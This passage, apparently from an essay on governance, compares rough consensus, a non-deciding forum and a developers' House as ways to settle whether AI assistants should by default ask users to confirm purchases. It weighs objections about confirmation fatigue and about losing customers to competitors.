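Under rough consensus, the outcome depends on why the four developers object. Suppose they argue that people who see constant requests for confirmation will soon click "yes" without reading, so the default won't protect anyone. The group could test that and might limit the rule to purchases above a certain amount. If the tests show the developers are right and nobody finds a remedy, the default should fail even with 15 supporters. If their only complaint is that customers will switch to a less cautious competitor, the group must still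 consider it but may have good reason to go ahead. A chair has to decide when the group has done enough to address the objections, so the four companies will scrutinize who appointed the chair.

The forum avoids this difficulty because it makes no decisions. Its report might persuade a regulator or a developer to act, but in the meantime each assistant keeps its current default.

Even if the vote succeeded, the four opposed developers could ignore the default unless a contract or law bound them. If they did, only customers of the three supporters would face the extra step, and some of those three might regret their votes. The developers' House would have prevented that by stopping the rule. But because a vote in a House does not require reasons, it would have stopped the rule just as easily whether the opponents were right about careless clicking or only worried about sales.
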